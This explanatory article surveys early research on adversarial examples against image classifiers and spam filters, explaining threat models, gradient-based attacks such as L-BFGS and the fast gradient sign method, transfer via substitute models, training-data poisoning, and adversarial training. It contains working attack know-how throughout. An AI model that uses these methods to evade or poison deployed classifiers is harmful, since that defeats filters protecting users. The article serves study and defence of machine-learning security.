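# Early research on attacking deep neural networks with small input changes, and who paid for it

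## Classifiers, perturbations and attackers: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The alteration is called the perturbation, and on a photograph it can be too faint to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding such inputs for deep neural networks, which then had the best results in image and speech recognition. The basic technique is older than deep networks, and spammers had already been using it against email filters for about a decade. Over the next five years, other groups extended the finding to online services, voice commands and road signs. Technology companies, military research offices and charitable foundations paid for the work, and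 some papers had more than one of these kinds of funder.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, and researchers usually scale them so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The classifier computes one score per label from these numbers. A common last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and people usually read that probability as the model's confidence.

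A simple classifier might take an image of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, and assign it one of two labels, A or B. The score for A is 2x₁ + 3x₃ − 0.6, and the score for B is x₂ + 2x₄. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 scores 1.9 for A and 1.5 for B. The softmax converts these scores into a probability of about 60% for A, so the classifier's answer is A.

The multipliers in this example are called weights, and the constant is called a bias. A deep neural network has many layers of weights and biases. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. Without activation functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum like the one above.

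A training program sets the weights using inputs with known labels and a measure of error, often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The gradient of the error is a list of the rates at which the error changes as each weight changes. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this many times. Suppose the grey image belongs to A. The gradient for A's weight on x₁ is then about −0.20, so the error falls as the weight rises, and a step of one tenth of the gradient takes the weight from 2 to 2.02.

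An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the error changes as each pixel changes. This calculation is nearly the same as the one used in training, and the training software can already do it. For the grey image, the four values are about −0.80, +0.40, −1.20 and +0.80, so darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two will push the model towards a mistake. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe the earliest attacks on deep networks as taking the gradients that training would use to update the network and using them to update the input instead.

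### How large is a change?

There are several ways to turn the grey image into a B. Moving all four pixels by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, changes the scores to 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. Darkening only the third pixel, by 0.2, gives 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B. Which change is smaller depends on the norm, the measure of the perturbation's size. The L0 norm counts the values that change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

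| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, −0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two perturbations are equal in L2, but the single-pixel change is smaller in L0 and larger in L∞. A claim that an attack needs "only a tiny change" therefore means little unless the norm is given. The choice of norm also affects how the altered image looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field first posted in 2017, Biggio and Roli note that limiting L2 or L∞ produces a slight blur over the whole image, while limiting L1, the sum of the absolute changes, alters a few pixels strongly and looks like scattered salt and pepper. These norms are computable stand-ins for what a person sees, not measures of it.

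### MNIST and ImageNet

Two image collections recur in this research, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers, and the classifier assigns it one of ten labels. ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled colour photographs of objects and animals. Networks for MNIST are small and quick to train, which makes it a convenient first test. But a digit on a blank background is very different from a street scene, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

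### What the attacker wants and knows

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Papernot and colleagues drew one up for deep networks, with four goals and five levels of knowledge.

The mildest goal is confidence reduction, where the label stays correct but its probability drops. In misclassification, the attacker wants any wrong label. In targeted misclassification, the attacker produces an input that the model assigns to a chosen label, and the input need not look like anything. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a noise-filled picture that a network labelled a television with high confidence. The most demanding goal is source/target misclassification, where the attacker starts from a given input, such as a handwritten 3, and must make the model return a chosen wrong label, such as 7.

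The levels of knowledge run roughly from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

- Training data and network architecture. The attacker has the training set, the training method and the complete network, and can simulate the whole system.
- Network architecture. The attacker has the network with its weights and biases, but not the data. (Many writers use "architecture" for the layout of the layers alone.)
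- Training data. The attacker can collect similar data but does not know the network, and so trains a common type of network on that data as a stand-in.
- Oracle. The attacker can submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps with a cap on their number.
- Samples. The attacker has a collection of inputs with their outputs and cannot submit new ones. Papernot and colleagues expected such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities.

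Their own attack, which alters a few selected pixels, pairs the most demanding goal with knowledge of the network but not of its data.

Simpler terms have largely replaced the five levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box category for cases in between. They doubt that an attacker ever has literally "zero knowledge", because anyone attacking a network that sorts pictures of animals knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

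"Targeted" also has two meanings. In most work on deep networks, a targeted attack forces one particular wrong answer, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. In the older security literature, the word describes whose data the attacker is after, so a targeted attack is aimed at a specific set of inputs rather than any input. Biggio and Roli keep the older sense and use "error-specific" for the newer one.

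Researchers also disagree about what the attacker should optimise. Papernot and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that produces the desired output. *Wild Patterns* treats this as a misconception when the subject is security, because a real attacker who can make a larger change would use the whole allowance to make the model as confident as possible in its error. On this view, the useful result is a curve showing how accuracy falls as the allowance grows. The objection seems right for judging a defence, but the smallest perturbation still shows how sensitive a model is, which was the original question.

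### Evasion before deep networks

The first systematic attacks were on spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in which every change to a message has a cost to the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost. They assumed the spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

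In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the same two researchers measured what a less informed spammer could do. They trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter gave every word a weight, added up the weights and compared the sum with a threshold, so a spammer could hide a message by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, but adding words common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked. With a well-chosen source of such words, adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter, without any feedback from the filter.

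With test messages, the number fell to 30. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it word by word until the filter blocks it, which leaves it just past the threshold. The spammer then adds candidate words to that message one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. This is a black-box attack, although it wasn't called one, but it requires access to the filter.

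*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) placed such attacks in a wider scheme. Its main distinction is between exploratory attacks, which probe a trained model, and causative attacks, which tamper with the training data. These are now usually called evasion and poisoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) gave a clear example of poisoning. Messages containing a whole dictionary entered a filter's training set as spam, and the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages made the filter useless, although those messages were so long that they contained a far larger share of the words. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, because the model is already trained and the attacker can change only its input.

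Spam filters of this kind are linear: they add up weighted inputs. Around 2010 many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion better. *Wild Patterns* recounts how Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about how the detector would fare against an attack designed for it.

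Biggio, Corona and colleagues supplied one the same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their method follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, from "malicious" towards "legitimate", and stays within a maximum distance of the original file. For a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, the gradient for input i is

g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

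where δₖ is the output of hidden neuron k, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that neuron, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the output. Anyone who has the weights can compute it.

In the main experiment the inputs were counts of keywords in PDF files. Removing content can break a file, so the attack could only add keywords. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The neural networks looked much more robust because the search stalled on them. When a network's output g is close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is almost zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the search stops early. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the file towards regions where legitimate files are common, which let the search continue.

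They also tested an attacker who had neither the model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, had the target model label them, trained a substitute model on them and attacked the substitute. Files made to evade the substitute evaded the real target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of the target. Many black-box attacks rely on this effect, which later writers call transfer.

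Biggio and Roli complain that work on deep networks often dates the field to 2014 and rediscovers what security researchers already knew. They have a stake in this claim because they co-wrote the 2013 paper, and their survey overstates one of its results. The survey credits the paper with adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers on MNIST, but the paper describes its MNIST target as linear. The dates still support their main complaint, since gradient attacks on neural networks and attacks transferred from a substitute model were both in print in 2013. However, those networks had a single hidden layer and took keyword counts as input, and nobody had yet tried the same attacks on a deep network that recognised photographs.

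## Image changes too small to see (Google and NYU, 2013)

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013. Three of the seven worked at Google, three at New York University (one of them also at Facebook), and the seventh, Ian Goodfellow, was at the University of Montreal. Most computer-vision researchers assumed that if a network classifies a photograph correctly, it should also correctly classify every image very close to it, because an imperceptible change doesn't alter what the photograph shows. Adding random noise to images had given little reason to doubt this, but Szegedy and colleagues questioned it and searched for exceptions by calculation. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

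### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

The attack starts from an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a label l that the attacker has chosen. It looks for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the label the network returns, and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm. The limits on the pixel values keep the result a valid image.

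For the four-pixel classifier in the background section, the score for A minus the score for B is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.6, which equals 0.4 for the grey image. The smallest change in L2 norm that makes the scores equal moves each pixel in proportion to its multiplier, by −0.044, +0.022, −0.067 and +0.044. Its norm is 0.094, less than half that of either change in the earlier table. A slightly larger change in the same direction makes the answer B.

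A deep network allows no such shortcut, because the effect of each pixel depends on all the others. The label also jumps abruptly from one value to another, so it has no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the strict requirement with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is the training error, computed as if l were the correct label, so it falls as the network gives l a higher probability. Minimizing the first term keeps the changed image close to the original, while minimizing the second makes the network favour l. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

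For a fixed c, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel within its permitted range. Methods of this kind need a lot of computation when a network has hundreds of millions of weights to train, but here the only unknowns are the pixel values. Tabacof and Valle (2015) rebuilt the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* and counted 784 unknowns for MNIST and 146,523 for their ImageNet network.

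The remaining choice is c, the weight on the size of the change. If c is too large, L-BFGS changes the image too little to change the label, and if it is too small, L-BFGS changes the image more than it needs to. The best value is the largest c at which the label still changes. (The paper has "minimum", apparently a slip. Carlini and Wagner, restating the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), look for whichever c gives the closest adversarial example.) Tabacof and Valle put the constant in front of the loss instead, so they wanted the smallest one that worked. They started with a tiny constant and doubled it until the label changed. Then they repeatedly tested the midpoint between the highest constant that had failed and the lowest that had worked, running L-BFGS again each time.

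This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. A deep network's loss has many dips, and L-BFGS can settle in one that isn't the lowest. The sizes in the paper are therefore upper limits on the smallest change that works. The attack is white-box and targeted.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on several small MNIST classifiers and two large networks, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. QuocNet had about a billion parameters and was trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers added a classifier to it that separated cars from everything else. For every sample they tried on every network, they found a very similar image that the network misclassified. In the AlexNet examples they printed, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". They chose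 those photographs at random and did not filter the results afterwards.

The average distortion over 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065. For MNIST, the researchers defined distortion as the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value. If they measured AlexNet the same way, 0.0065 is less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

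The MNIST changes were about ten times larger than the changes to the photographs. Two networks with two hidden layers misclassified every training image at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Changes of this size are easier to see, so the evidence for invisible changes comes mainly from the photographs.

Random noise did far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Calculated changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The discovery was how little change was needed, not the zero accuracy, since the search continues until the network is wrong.

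Geometry explains much of this gap. In a linear classifier, only the part of a change that lies along the weights affects the score, and a random change in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in any one direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must therefore be about √d times as large as the best calculated change to fool a linear classifier. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between labels curve only slightly.

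An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel has a total length of about √784, or 28, of which only about 1 points in any given direction. A calculated change of 0.06 per pixel has a length of about 1.7, all of it in the harmful direction. On this account, resistance to random noise is expected in high dimensions and is weak evidence of how close an image lies to a boundary.

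The effect also did not require a deep network. A purely linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% misclassified images after an average distortion of 0.062, about the distortion needed for the two-layer networks with errors near 1.6%. Training the linear classifier with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the required distortion to 0.14 but also raised its test error to 20%.

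### Do the same changes fool other networks?

Biggio and colleagues had already evaded PDF detectors with files designed to fool a substitute model. Szegedy and colleagues measured the same effect, called transfer, between networks with several layers. They made adversarial examples for each of six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five.

Some of the classifiers often misclassified even unaltered images, so their errors on the altered ones must be compared with that baseline. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made on one two-layer network, but also 21.2% of the unaltered images, so those examples had no visible effect on it. The clearest evidence that examples made on one network can fool another comes from the two-layer networks, which made no mistakes on the unaltered training images or on the same images with noise of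 0.1. The network with 100 neurons per layer misclassified 20.3% of the examples made on the network with 200, which misclassified 6.6% of the examples made on the smaller network.

All six classifiers had learned from the same images, so their errors might have come from quirks of those images. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, and made adversarial examples from the separate test images. They also enlarged each perturbation, by about two thirds on average, to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong.

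| Examples made on | Network tested | Minimum size (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, 100 + 100 neurons | First half, 123 + 456 neurons | 26.2% | 98% |
| First half, 100 + 100 neurons | Second half, 100 + 100 neurons | 5.9% | 43% |
| First half, 123 + 456 neurons | First half, 100 + 100 neurons | 6.25% | 96% |
| First half, 123 + 456 neurons | Second half, 100 + 100 neurons | 5.1% | 22% |
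| Second half, 100 + 100 neurons | First half, 100 + 100 neurons | 8.2% | 27% |
| Second half, 100 + 100 neurons | First half, 123 + 456 neurons | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of equal size | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Changes of the minimum size transferred weakly between networks trained on separate data. The error rate in the second row is 5.9%, compared with 2.1% for unaltered test images and 2.4% for noise of equal size, so the calculated changes fooled the other network on only about four more images in a hundred. The paper's phrase "a relatively large fraction" is too strong for these cases. It fits the enlarged changes much better, since their error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for equal noise, is hard to explain by chance or general damage to the image.

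The difference is probably because the smallest successful change moves the image just past the first network's boundary, and a second network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Moving the image further makes it more likely to cross the second boundary too. This supports Biggio and Roli's argument that a real attacker would use the whole allowance.

The experiment used only three small networks, none with the convolutional layers that AlexNet uses to scan a photograph for patterns, and both halves of the data came from MNIST. The paper includes no transfer figures for AlexNet or QuocNet.

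Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on a mix of ordinary images and adversarial examples, which they continually replaced with new ones. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The method worked only when they also made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs and trained the later layers on those. These error rates are for ordinary images, so they don't measure whether the network became harder to attack. The method was also slow because each new example needed its own L-BFGS search.

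### How far can a network stretch a change?

The paper also tries to measure instability from the weights alone. For each layer k, Szegedy and colleagues looked for a number Lₖ such that a change of length ‖r‖ in the layer's input never changes its output by more than Lₖ‖r‖. The smallest such number is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

A typical AlexNet layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. When the outputs for two inputs are subtracted, the biases cancel. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves the outputs further apart. The layer can therefore multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of W, which standard software can compute. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, don't increase the distance.

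The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its last three layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. A change can pass through all eight layers, so the bounds multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers.

This bound guarantees very little. If the correct label scores 10 points higher than the next label, the bound rules out a wrong answer only for changes with an L2 norm below about 0.000009, while the changes to the ostrich images were roughly 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that a small change can fool the network, though small bounds would guarantee that none can. They suggested penalizing the bounds during training.

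*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) credits the 2013 paper with the first upper bound on how much a neural network can stretch a change in its input. It proves that computing the exact maximum is NP-hard even with two layers, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. It also explains why the bound, which multiplies together the maximum stretch of each layer, can be too high. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. In a ten-layer network with just two inputs, which Scaman and Virmaux could search almost exhaustively, the product was about 19,000 and the largest stretch they found was 17.1.

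Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with different weights. The product was 2,510, but the largest local stretch at 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. Even so, moving photographs by around 1% of the image's length in the direction of greatest stretch was enough to alter the label, so the network could fail without its convolutional layers magnifying a change thousands of times.

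A speaker at a Carnegie Mellon reading group had made a related objection much earlier, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014): a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, while adversarial examples depend on the network's behavior near particular images. The bounds also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

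### Rare, but close to almost every image

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in their closing discussion how a network could do well on new images even though nearly every one has a nearly identical version that it misclassifies. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to almost every image.

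Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves like this. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and it is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier would pass any random test. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, so an arbitrarily small change to any input can produce an error. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would give a network such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the networks' high nonlinearity.

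The analogy cannot be literally true of these networks, because their scores change continuously with the pixels. An image that a network classifies correctly by a clear margin therefore has a small region around it with no errors, and the stability bounds give a minimum size for that region. The analogy can still hold loosely, if errors are near almost every image but occupy very little space.

Later tests counted against the second half of that claim. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 trials per image at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbations to move all the images away from the wrong labels, so the errors were not isolated points. The unaltered photographs were even more stable. Fawzi and colleagues showed that for a linear classifier, an attacker restricted to a random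 1% of the available dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which might still be invisible in a photograph.

Goodfellow, Szegedy and a third researcher replaced the guess with an explanation based on linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the idea of small pockets as refuted but notes that no explanation is universally accepted.

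## An attack in one gradient step (Google, 2014)

L-BFGS computes many gradients for every image it alters. By late 2014 Ian Goodfellow had joined Google, and he, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy found that one gradient is often enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* they named their attack the fast gradient sign method. The altered image is

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where x is the original image, J is the training error for the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is that error's gradient over the pixels. The sign function throws away the size of each entry and keeps only +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error. The attack is white-box and untargeted.

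The earlier change of −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 to the four-pixel grey image was a step of this kind, with ε = 0.1.

### How small changes add up

If a linear classifier has a weight wᵢ for each pixel and the attacker changes each pixel by ηᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢηᵢ. No pixel may move by more than ε, so no term in this sum can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and uses the whole allowance. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

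ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With two labels, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this change.

If an MNIST image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.05, and ε = 0.1, then each pixel moves the score by 0.005, and the aligned change moves it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically √784 × 0.005, or about 0.14. The two changes are equal in L0, L2 and L∞, but the aligned one has 28 times the effect. If the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 95%, the aligned change would cut this to 27%, while the random one would leave it at about 94%.

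The ratio between the two effects is again √n, or about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The aligned change grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size. Larger inputs usually come with smaller weights, and if the weights shrink as 1/√n, the aligned change grows as √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work. Designers prefer activation functions that are straight lines over much of their range, because networks built from them are easier to train. The attack assumes that the error changes linearly near the original image. If the error curved sharply there, a single step would often fail.

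### Results on digits and photographs

The attack worked on every type of classifier the researchers tried. In a maxout network, each neuron returns the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
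|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and about four times the typical change per pixel that L-BFGS had needed on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. So the MNIST figures are evidence that the attack is fast and reliable, but not that people can't see the changes.

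"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a photograph of a panda to show that the change can be invisible. The researchers altered the photograph with an ε of 0.007, which is one step on the scale of 256 brightness levels after conversion to the numbers that GoogLeNet, Google's ImageNet classifier, takes as input. GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. The picture became the standard illustration of the subject, but it is a single example, and the paper reports no error rate for ImageNet.

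Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, later compared random and calculated signs on photographs. Their four test networks correctly classified an average of 81.8% of 200 ImageNet photographs. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 at every pixel had no effect on the networks' decisions. The researchers then averaged perturbations that a multi-step attack had computed on 270 other networks, and used the signs of that average to decide whether to add or subtract 0.02. This cut average accuracy to 13.2%.

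The RBF network is the exception in the table. It made many mistakes, but its confidence when wrong was only 1.2%, because its confidence falls as images become less like the patterns it has stored. But such networks generalise poorly to new images, and deep versions proved hard to train.

### Training on the attack

Because one gradient is cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. They minimised the average of two errors, one on the original image and one on the altered image with its correct label:

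½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ))

For a linear classifier with two labels, the attack always reduces the correct label's lead by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which was 3.92 in the example above. Because of the second term, training must either build a lead larger than that or shrink the weights.

On ordinary test digits, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs.

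The error on attacked digits changed more, falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with an error of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. This fits the linear example, since noise that hardly moves the score gives the network little to learn from.

The 17.9% error rate probably understates how easily the retrained network could be fooled. Examples made on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with full knowledge of the retrained network. That knowledge should help an attacker, so the one-step attack was probably missing some errors. The retrained network was also still 81.4% confident, on average, in the mistakes it did make. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues note in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that attacks with several steps soon defeated networks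 trained this way. Later forms of adversarial training, which use multi-step attacks, do make networks harder to fool, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to allow for that.

### Is excess linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought their explanation also accounted for transfer. If the error is close to linear, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and any sufficiently large change that points roughly along the gradient will fool the network. Networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights, so changes in similar directions should fool them.

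They tested this by making adversarial digits on a maxout network and showing them to two other classifiers. When the other classifier was also wrong, the linear one chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Both figures are well above the 11% or so expected from picking one of the nine wrong labels at random, but linearity doesn't easily explain the RBF figure. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the RBF network must be partly linear, because it agreed with the linear classifier about as often as with the maxout network. They claimed only that linearity explains a significant share of transfer.

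The account also leaves room for adversarial training to work. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. But the account also implies that less linear networks should be harder to fool. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that less linear networks are not harder to fool, and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, whereas further steps would gain nothing if the error were truly linear.

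Linearity is a good explanation for why one gradient step so often succeeds, but a much weaker one for why training produces weights that respond to patterns nobody can see.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues, at MIT, proposed that the networks are picking up real information. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. If the two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could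 recognise it.

To test the idea, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a wrong label for each training image and altered the image slightly, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so that the network would return that label.
3. They stored the altered image with the wrong label, so that a picture of a deer might now carry the label "dog".
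4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

In a harsher version, each class received the label of the next class in the list, so every deer image was labeled "dog". A network that learned from the visible animal would classify real deer as dogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of dogs and help identify them.

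This offers a simple explanation for transfer, because two networks trained on the same kind of data will find many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled images. The types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

If the theory is right, removing the fragile patterns from the images should let ordinary training produce a sturdier network. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network given ordinary training on the rebuilt images classified 21.85% of test photographs correctly under attack, compared with 0% for one trained on the originals. The adversarially trained network scored 70.9%, so the rebuilt images carried over only part of its resistance.

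Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the random-label images also contained faint traces of robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to these traces, so the random-label result overstates what fragile patterns can do alone.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. His attack pushed an image towards the wrong label on one network while keeping it correctly labelled on ten others. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples fooled a newly trained network into the same answer. For a standard attack, the figure was 52.1%. When he repeated the next-label experiment with his examples, the new network classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly.

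Nakkiran also found that the standard attack produced a weaker version of the MIT result when he limited how much any one value could change. The new network gave 23.7% of test photographs their correct label and 40.4% the next label in the list, so it had relied more on the visible object than on the fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their own networks had relied more on the fragile patterns, and that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also said his main result supported their view, since the examples without useful patterns were the ones that failed to transfer.

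*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the dispute, emphasises that the sceptics replicated and extended the MIT findings. That emphasis is fair when the question is whether useful fragile patterns exist. But Nakkiran's examples are adversarial examples too, and a network that ignored every fragile pattern might still make similar errors.

It is also unclear whether the patterns are entirely beyond human perception. Menn and colleagues averaged 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, reversed their signs and increased the contrast. Twelve people then matched each result to one of 20 classes. They picked the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. So one effect of the attack is to weaken features that people also use, although nobody would notice this in a single altered photograph.

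### Does high dimension make errors unavoidable?

Some mathematicians have tried to explain these attacks using how distance behaves in high dimensions, without any facts about networks or training. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a hemisphere and all the points within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. In 784 dimensions, they cover at least 98.7%, according to a formula that Shafahi and colleagues use. Any other region that covers half the sphere expands at least as much. So if a classifier gives a label to no more than half of the sphere, nearly all the points with that label lie close to points without it.

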